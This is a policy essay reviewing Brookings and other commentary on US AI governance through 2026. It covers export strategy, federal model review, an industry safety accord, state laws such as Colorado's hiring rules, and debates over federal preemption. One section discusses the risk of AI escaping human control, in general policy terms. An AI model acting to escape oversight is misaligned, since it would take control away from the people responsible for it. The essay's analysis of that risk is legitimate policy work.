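An order accompanying the plan promoted exports of American AI as a "full-stack" package of computing hardware, data systems, models and applications. Kerry thought the United States had a lot to sell but was wrong to sell it as a package. Many governments want "AI sovereignty," meaning some control over the AI they depend on. Most of them know they cannot do entirely without American technology, so they look for a few areas in which to build their own. An all-or-nothing offer makes that compromise harder and could increase their fear of dependence.

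A year later, the administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which gave foreign governments a much better reason to worry. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) wrote that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy." He compared the episode with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. President Obama had assured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people abroad and led foreign customers to look for alternatives. Kerry reported that 46 countries were already putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects.

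He was right in 2025 that dependence on American AI was a sensitive subject, although the crisis came from withholding models, not packaging them. The damage is harder to judge. Countries had begun those 135 projects for several reasons, including supply chains and national security. In late June 2026, ten more partners, including the European Union, joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Governments may well be working with Washington while trying to depend on it less.

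### Health care, business and the regions

Niam Yaraghi wrote the most favorable of the 14 reactions in the Brookings round-up. He thought the plan "gets many things right," including open-source models, secure access to government data, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and looser rules. In medicine, he expected these to speed up drug discovery, diagnosis and personalized treatment. He also liked the plan's emphasis on AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. He was concerned that the plan said too little about privacy and about connecting AI to existing health record systems, and that it did not require clinicians to stay involved in decisions.

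Ivan Lopez objected to the plan's "try-first" culture. He cited a review that found only 5 percent of studies of large language models in health care used data from real patient care. A model that does well on one hospital's data can fail at another, so he doubted that the plan's shared testing facilities would be enough. He wanted hospitals to run trials on their own patients before relying on a system, with help for hospitals that could not afford them.

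Lopez and Yaraghi agree more than their conclusions suggest, since Lopez welcomed the plan's investment in evaluation and Yaraghi wanted safe experiments. They disagree about what to do while the evidence is still thin. The 5 percent figure shows that researchers had tested these systems poorly, but not that the systems were harming patients. Still, Lopez has the better argument for tools that influence diagnosis or emergency care, where a hospital may discover a mistake only after it has harmed a patient, though a tool that drafts billing letters needs less caution.

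Landry Signé praised the plan for giving the private sector a leading role, cutting red tape and training workers. But he thought it neglected accountability and made too little use of regulators. In his view, technology moves faster than law, and agencies that respond separately can slow adoption and weaken protection. He proposed "agile governance," in which regulators work with companies and the public, try out rules and revise them. Wheeler wanted something similar, but Signé thought more highly of the plan.

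Mark Muro judged the plan against Brookings research on how ready American regions are for AI. He thought it did fairly well on talent, research and business adoption, and praised its attention to energy and data centers. The plan included little on helping displaced workers or building up regional industries, and no proposal to attract more foreign students. He concluded that it could be "moderately helpful" if the government implemented it thoughtfully and paid for it. The NSF cuts raise doubts about that funding.

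### The return of government review

In 2026, fears about cyberattacks pushed the administration toward oversight it had resisted. Officials publicly opposed an AI regulator but privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach could not last, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). They improvised controls twice that summer, first on Anthropic's models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

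Trump signed an order on AI and security on June 2. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasized the order's measures to defend government computer systems. The order also created a classified process for deciding which frontier models it covers. Developers of those models may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The administration had first considered 90 days, according to Kerry. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the result as a retreat from a brief interest in licensing.

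Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on their own tests. Trump's goes further by asking for access to the model itself, but it is weaker in that companies can refuse. It is unclear what officials would do with the 30 days. The Center for a New American Security's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a plan to vet models for national security risks, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the order never directly mentions testing. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge and gives NIST only a consultative role, although CAISI, which is part of NIST, already had testing agreements with five developers.

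Three days later Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. The new one gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. It also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company could now lose its contract over limits like Anthropic's on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Kerry asked Congress to replace the administration's "haphazard lurches" with a law. He wanted an orderly system for reviewing the most powerful models, and duties of reasonable care, transparency and privacy protection for AI more widely. Elham Tabassi, who directs Brookings' AI and Emerging Technology Initiative, and two co-authors considered a different approach in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations. They thought industry and the administration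 might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. In their view, its success would depend on its design.

### The company accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a looser "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Under its main terms, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) described them in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company would set up internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor to check them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee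 it. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

Wheeler had been arguing against this kind of arrangement all year. In July, he wanted the G7 governments to accept the AI companies' offer to set standards jointly with them, provided that officials and civil society took part and the results were enforceable (Brookings, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, 2026). In September, he argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI labs' decisions have to serve the public interest. In October, he responded to the accord in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), objecting that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

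The published terms support him. An outside auditor is an improvement on a company's unsupported word, but the auditor checks whether the controls the company wrote are working, so a company with modest controls could pass easily. The terms that Rugaber and colleagues describe set no penalty for failing the audit or leaving the accord. The accord could still matter if Congress later turns it into law, because the companies would already have the auditors and committees in place.

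### More room for catastrophic risk

Brookings scholars had written little about the risk that AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Korinek came closest in 2023, when he focused on frontier systems. None of the 14 reactions to the AI Action Plan was about loss of control.

Twelve days before the plan came out, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued mainly that these risks should be a lower priority. It accepted that a highly capable system given a badly specified goal could be extremely dangerous, and that developers had not solved this problem. But it said that progress seemed to be slowing, and cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a human technician's level, and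 concluded that there was plenty of time.

That conclusion has held up poorly. According to Tanner and colleagues, a UN scientific panel reported a year later that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The argument that a badly specified goal is dangerous does not depend on the slow timeline, and it is more urgent if progress is faster.

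Another reason the subject got little space was that other dangers seemed closer. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (March 2026), Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, ranked "doomsday scenarios" below the concentration of AI decisions in a few companies. They wanted an expert federal agency to set rules for those companies. Such an agency could also help with catastrophic risk, since a lab that nobody holds accountable on competition or privacy isn't accountable on safety either.

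By September 2026, existential risk had moved to the center of Brookings' AI commentary. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026) was a full round-up on the subject, the format Brookings had used for the 2023 order and the AI Action Plan. West, Wheeler and Bill Galston discussed safety proposals in the Brookings podcast *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026). Catastrophic risk was clearly getting more attention than before, though that did not mean contributors agreed the danger was near. In another Brookings podcast that month, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Tabassi and Kyle Chan spent part of the discussion on whether existential fears were overshadowing more immediate threats.

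## Congress, the states and who writes the rules

Brookings scholars were asking Congress for an AI law before Kerry did in 2026. In 2023 Engler, Wheeler and MacCarthy each proposed that Congress give regulators more power over AI, but they disagreed about which regulators should get it. Congress adopted none of their proposals, and the states began writing their own rules.

### Engler's plan for existing agencies

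In *Proposing the CASC*, Engler (2023) suggested that Congress close gaps in the law by granting two new powers to a list of existing agencies. For example, the EEOC lacks power over vendors of hiring software, and companies that sell algorithmic credit scores fall outside the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* gives the full version of the proposal.

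One is the administrative subpoena, a demand for evidence that an agency can issue without going to court first. An agency could use it to get an algorithm's data, code and documentation from whoever built or used it. The other is the power to write binding rules for a whole category of algorithm, such as résumé screeners. Before doing so, the agency would have to show three things:

- The category can put people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services at risk.
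- All the systems in the category together affect more than a set number of US residents, or more than 25 percent of a particular group, such as an occupation.
- The agency already regulates the kind of decision that the algorithms influence.

The agency would then choose requirements to fit the risk. It could require companies to tell people that an algorithm is in use, explain its decisions, let people correct their data, test for accuracy and discrimination, or offer an alternative without the algorithm. Most of these requirements resemble the Blueprint's principles, which agencies could have enforced one category at a time.

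Engler still opposed a central AI regulator because, as he had argued about home valuation, it would split oversight of a single process. In hiring, one agency would oversee the recruiter and another the software that ranks the recruiter's candidates.

He also thought the 25 percent and population tests would protect start-ups, but they protect only those that invent a new category. Agencies would count all vendors together, so a two-person company selling a résumé screener could face the same rules as the market leader.

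Engler also acknowledged that rulemaking takes years, lags behind new technology and often stalls when the presidency changes hands. He thought updating every civil rights and consumer protection law would be better, but might be politically impossible. FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation would give more authority* presented the plan as an imperfect solution. His worry about changes of president looks well founded, since in 2025 the Trump administration halted much of the work of the CFPB, one of the agencies on his list, and tried to lay off most of its staff.

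### A new agency, and what it should regulate

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, Wheeler called for a specialized agency with well-paid experts rather than starting with existing agencies. He pointed out that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914, and argued that agencies working sector by sector would never produce a national policy.

Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* explains how Wheeler's agency would work. The agency would identify a problem, publish its own analysis and set a deadline. A group from industry, civil society and government would then draft a code of conduct. The agency could approve or edit the draft line by line, and would enforce the result. Wheeler modeled this process on FINRA and the industry-led body that writes rules to prevent power blackouts, so he was proposing something like a FINRA for AI three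 years before Tabassi and her co-authors discussed one.

Wheeler was wary of licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed to the Senate that May. He compared a federal license to "building a moat around your castle," because it protects the companies that already have one. His own plan has a milder form of the same problem, since the largest companies can most easily spare staff to draft codes. The agency's power to edit the drafts is the main safeguard against this.

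MacCarthy also wanted a new regulator, but for digital platforms. The agency described in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy 2023) would oversee social media, search, online marketplaces, mobile apps and advertising technology. It would police AI that those businesses used to invade privacy or suppress competition, but it would not regulate AI as such or the companies that provide general-purpose models. That October, in *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023), MacCarthy urged Congress to put Engler's idea at the top of its agenda, partly because the idea required no new AI regulator.

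MacCarthy also wanted Congress to deal with harms that existing law did not cover. He backed a national privacy bill and the Honest Ads Act, which would require online political ads to identify their sponsors. He welcomed two bills to create a digital regulator, one from Senators Warren and Graham and the other from Senators Bennet and Welch. Wheeler had also praised the Bennet-Welch bill, though he and MacCarthy disagreed about how much of AI the new agency should regulate.

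MacCarthy's approach works well for hiring or credit, where a regulator already knows the field. It works less well for a company whose model goes into thousands of products, because no sectoral agency is responsible for the model itself. Korinek wanted a separate agency for that reason. In May 2023 MacCarthy left open whether to create one, and by 2026 he had moved much closer to Korinek's position.

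### What the states did

State legislators introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). Most of those that passed were narrow. More than half the states had legislated on deepfakes, and at least 16 passed bills that year on AI in elections.

Colorado went further in May 2024 with a law on high-risk systems, covering any AI system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision" in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Governors elsewhere vetoed broad bills. Glenn Youngkin rejected Virginia's because he thought it would dampen innovation. In California, Gavin Newsom rejected a bill on frontier models, saying that the state needed safety standards but should base them on evidence about what AI systems can do. He signed 18 narrower AI laws the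 same year.

The Brookings article also predicted that state attorneys general would become more important, even without new laws. New Jersey's attorney general had issued guidance that the state's discrimination law applies to automated tools, and Texas's had reached a settlement with a health care AI company over allegedly deceptive claims. The article contrasted this activity with the Trump administration's lack of interest in civil rights and consumer protection.

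In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into that year's budget bill. A Brookings article agreed that Congress should set national standards, but objected that the moratorium would stop state oversight of privacy and civil rights before any federal standard replaced it. It conceded that state action could produce "a patchwork of uneven mandates" and that differences in enforcement make compliance harder.

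### One hiring tool under different rules

Suppose a small company sells software that ranks job applicants, and an employer in Denver uses it.

The Colorado General Assembly's law *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required the vendor to take reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. It lists steps that would have created a presumption of reasonable care. The vendor would have had to give the employer the information for an impact assessment, publish how it managed discrimination risks, and report newly discovered risks to the attorney general within 90 days. The employer would have had to complete the assessment, run a risk management program, and check every year that the software was not discriminating.

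Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so no one ever had to meet these requirements. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts that legislators moved the start date from February 1, 2026, to June 30. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The new law asks much less of the vendor. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), it must tell the employer:

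- what the software is for, and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- what categories of data it used for training, as far as it knows
- what the software's known limitations are
- how the employer should monitor it and have a person review its output

The vendor must also announce significant updates and keep records for three years. This law no longer requires the vendor to look for discrimination.

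The employer must notify applicants that it uses the software. If the software materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The rejected applicant can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" and can correct false information, such as a wrong employment date, but not the score.

The replacement keeps one strong provision. If an applicant sues under Colorado's existing discrimination law, the vendor can be liable for its share of the fault, as long as the employer used the software as intended. The vendor cannot use a contract to make the employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination. In Colorado, this partly closes the gap Engler found in the EEOC's powers.

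The moratorium would have blocked both versions. Its definition of AI included software that issues a "score, classification, or recommendation" to materially influence a human decision, as the vendor's product does. The vendor would have owed no duties under Colorado's AI law for ten years. Ordinary discrimination law would still have applied to the employer, but an applicant might never have learned that software was involved. The moratorium also covered civil liability, so Colorado might not have been able to enforce its rule on sharing fault.

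The effect on this vendor of a federal standard that preempts state law would depend on the standard's terms. If Congress combined preemption with Engler's plan, the EEOC could require tests for accuracy and discrimination, which is more than Colorado now requires. If the standard covered only the most advanced models but still displaced state rules on hiring software, the vendor would have no new obligations and applicants would lose their right to an explanation.

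### The case for preemption

Five days before the Brookings article appeared, Frazier and Thierer (2025) made the opposite case in *1,000 AI Bills*, published in Lawfare. Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Legislators, mostly in the states, had introduced 1,000 AI bills in a little over four months, and Frazier and Thierer feared the result would slow American companies in competition with China.

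Frazier and Thierer objected to two kinds of state bill. The first kind regulates frontier models directly. They argued that because many leading developers are in California, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed would in effect have let one state set rules for the whole country. New York was considering annual outside inspections, and if several states did the same, a developer might need different auditors applying different standards. The second kind, which includes Colorado's law, tries to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Frazier and Thierer thought that terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague when applied to AI, and that start-ups and open-source developers would find it hardest to comply. They noted that Governor Polis had signed Colorado's law with misgivings and asked Congress for a national approach.

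They gave Congress two options. It could write a national standard that expressly displaces conflicting state rules, with exceptions for matters such as local policing and schools. Or it could pause new AI regulations for a "learning period," during which consumer protection law and other existing remedies would still apply.

The number of bills overstates the problem, because many never pass. Frazier and Thierer also approved of some of the thousand, including bills to study how governments use AI. Their precedents cast doubt on how temporary a pause, or "learning period", would be. Congress made its 1998 moratorium on certain internet taxes permanent in 2016, and its 2004 moratorium on some spaceflight regulations runs until 2028.

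The Brookings article answers the arguments for a single national rule best on discrimination. Existing law covers biased software, as New Jersey's guidance shows, but rejected applicants can't use that law unless they know about the software. The article says much less about frontier models, where the case for a single national rule is strongest. It also concedes that state laws form a patchwork but offers no way to reduce the cost.

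Colorado's experience partly supports each side. After complaints that its law was too complex, the legislature replaced it before it took effect, which supports Frazier and Thierer's view of the original. But the state made the correction itself, without preemption. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

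### Washington's attempts since the moratorium

The moratorium on state AI laws passed the House, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that uses lawsuits, conditions on federal funding and agency claims of preemption against state AI laws, as Arroyo (2025) described in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) explained that those laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

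On March 20, 2026, the White House released a set of legislative proposals for Congress, which CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes as a direct follow-up to the December order. The topics included child safety, copyright, liability protections and the preemption of state laws, according to the law firm Proskauer. Wheeler and Baer called this framework "empty."

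The administration also continued to target Colorado. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would require outside audits of frontier AI developers. In the most detailed Brookings response, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) supported the audits and also wanted to require a government license for every frontier model. NIST or a similar body would set the standards, and approved independent auditors would apply them. If the government did not act on an audit within a set time, the developer would receive approval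 automatically.

This is a big change for MacCarthy, who in 2023 did not want a digital regulator to oversee general-purpose models. The license would cover only the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so it is much narrower than general AI regulation. Wheeler's objection to licensing still applies, because a new competitor would have to pay for an audit, even though automatic approval would limit delays. Beier and MacCarthy criticized earlier laws for using computing power to decide which models to regulate, but did not say how they would identify a frontier model themselves.

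Beier and MacCarthy objected to the draft's distinction between developers and deployers because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both. They would put the duties on whoever provides a model to the public. That makes sense for a chatbot but is less clear for the hiring example, where the vendor might build its product on another company's model and the employer rejects the applicants.

Beier and MacCarthy proposed a compromise on preemption. Federal law alone would govern the gravest biological and cybersecurity risks, and states would keep their powers over consumer protection, local data privacy and injury lawsuits. This would give Frazier and Thierer a national rule where their argument is strongest and leave Colorado's hiring rules in place. The proposal does not settle who would regulate loss of control, which is on the licensing list but not among the risks reserved for federal law.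 Congress would also have to decide how much to preempt of the annual audit requirement for large models that Illinois has already passed with the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The rules due in January 2027

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law before the state replaced it. The court told the attorney general not to enforce that law, or a replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's coming request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

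Businesses also wanted more time, and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties under them. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this promise is not binding. Heavy enforcement seems unlikely in any case, because the legislature gave the office $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. That budget gives little support to the Brookings article's hopes about attorneys general.

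On November 20, after the 2026 elections, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1, 2027, as the start date for both Colorado's law and California's new rules on automated decisions. California's rules apply to hiring software only when it makes a decision without meaningful human involvement, and they exempt many smaller businesses. Colorado's law applies to businesses of any size whenever the software's output has more than a trivial effect on the decision. An employer whose recruiter carefully reviews every ranking would therefore owe applicants a notice in Colorado but not under California's rules. It could send the same notice in both states, but it would then tell some Californians more than the law requires.
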